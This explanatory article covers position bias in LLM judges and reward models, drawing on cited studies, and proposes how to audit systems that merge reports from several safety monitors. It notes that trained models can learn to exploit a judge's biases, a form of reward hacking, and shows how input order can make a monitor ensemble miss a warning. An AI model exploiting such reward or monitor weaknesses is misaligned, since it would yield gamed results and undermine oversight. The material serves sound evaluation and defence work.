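Judges also help train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge or *reward model* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge favors answers in a particular position, that bias becomes part of the reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models may learn to exploit a judge's biases instead of improving their answers.

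How much harm this does depends on whether anything about an answer is linked to its position. A simple version of the reward is

reward = quality + b × (1 if the judge reads the answer first, 0 otherwise)

If the order is random, every answer has the same chance of getting the bonus b, so the bonus only adds noise. But if software lists answers as they finish, short answers will tend to come first and get the bonus more often, so training will reward brevity.

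If the new model's answers always come first and an older model's second, the bonus for coming first exaggerates the new model's progress, although it favours all of the new model's answers equally. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first of two responses about 60% of the time. With such a judge, a new model that was no better than the old one could appear to win about 60% of comparisons.

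The size of the order effect depends heavily on which model is the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders. Excluding ties and consistent verdicts left 908 comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of these, it picked whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it picked whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons, of which 68 favoured the second position and 38 the first.

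Position can also matter within a single answer, where the model in training controls it directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by moving the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, and by listing the options in ordinary text with the correct one first or last. All five had a statistically significant position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. An older model strongly favoured the last option, while the newer ones each favoured at least one option over the others.

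Fein and colleagues then found a direction in each model's internal numbers that tracked position, and removed it. This significantly reduced the bias in three of the models. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

These results show that the bias exists in rewards. The researchers did not examine how much models pick up such biases during training, and other parts of training could strengthen or weaken them.

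Developers can also train the judge to be more consistent. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that reward a judge for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict in both orders. The judge in *Writing-Zero* at first favoured the later of two responses. During reinforcement learning, the share of its verdicts favouring the earlier response moved towards 50%, but that share kept varying between batches of training examples until the researchers added a correction for position bias.

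### What an audit should report

An audit can test the whole system before anyone relies on it. Bajaj and colleagues, who found large order effects in simulated loan decisions, argue that regulators should require evidence that multi-agent systems are robust to changes in how the agents interact. For a synthesizer, that means keeping the inputs fixed, changing their order and reporting at least four results.

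The audit should state how many input orders it tested and how it chose them. These should include the orders that the software produces, such as order of arrival. The audit should also repeat some orders unchanged, to allow for random variation.

The audit should define the flip rate and say how it treats ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* sorts pairs of verdicts into four categories: the judge picks the same winner in both orders, picks opposite winners, calls a tie in only one order, or calls a tie in both. If 100 pairs split 60, 10, 20 and 10 across these categories, the verdict reversed in 10% of pairs but changed in some way in 30%. In a monitoring system, a change from "alarm" to "unsure" could matter as much as a full reversal.

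Evaluations should report results for important cases, such as real warnings, separately, because an average that includes many ordinary cases can hide them. For a system that merges reports from several monitors, it would also help to state how high a risk each monitor must report, at each position in the input order, to trigger the alarm on its own.

The audit should place a report that disagrees with the rest at each position in the input and check whether it still affects the result or appears in the summary.

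For the three-monitor warning, the results would be:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders tested | All six |
| Flip rate | 8 of 15 pairs of orders, or 53%, with no change on repeats |
| Worst case | The system misses the warning |
| Lowest report that triggers the alarm alone | 46% from first place, 82% from second or third |
| Coverage of the minority report | The alarm sounds in two of six orders |

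Coverage is the hardest of these to measure, partly because "minority" has more than one meaning. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examined both people who thought their view differed from most Americans' and people whose comments software had flagged as unusual in content. Of everyone in at least one group, less than 10% were in both. One person who felt in the minority had made the common point that more data was needed on tariffs. Another person, who did not feel in the minority, had made the rare argument that tariffs encourage conversations about race. Summaries also covered the unusual comments less well than the rest. An audit that used only one definition would miss most of the people in the other group.

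Using a model to measure coverage introduces further errors. In the same study, general-purpose models' ratings of summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings, so people should check at least a sample.

To check whether its transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 random messages and had an agent search the transcripts for whoever had written each one. The agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. An earlier check on a smaller set of transcripts had initially traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors, which showed that much of the relevant activity was missing. An audit of a synthesizer could similarly draw random inputs, look for them in the output, and repeat the test with the inputs in other positions.

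The number of important cases limits what an audit can show. If a system misses none of 100 independent warnings, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 warnings with no misses.
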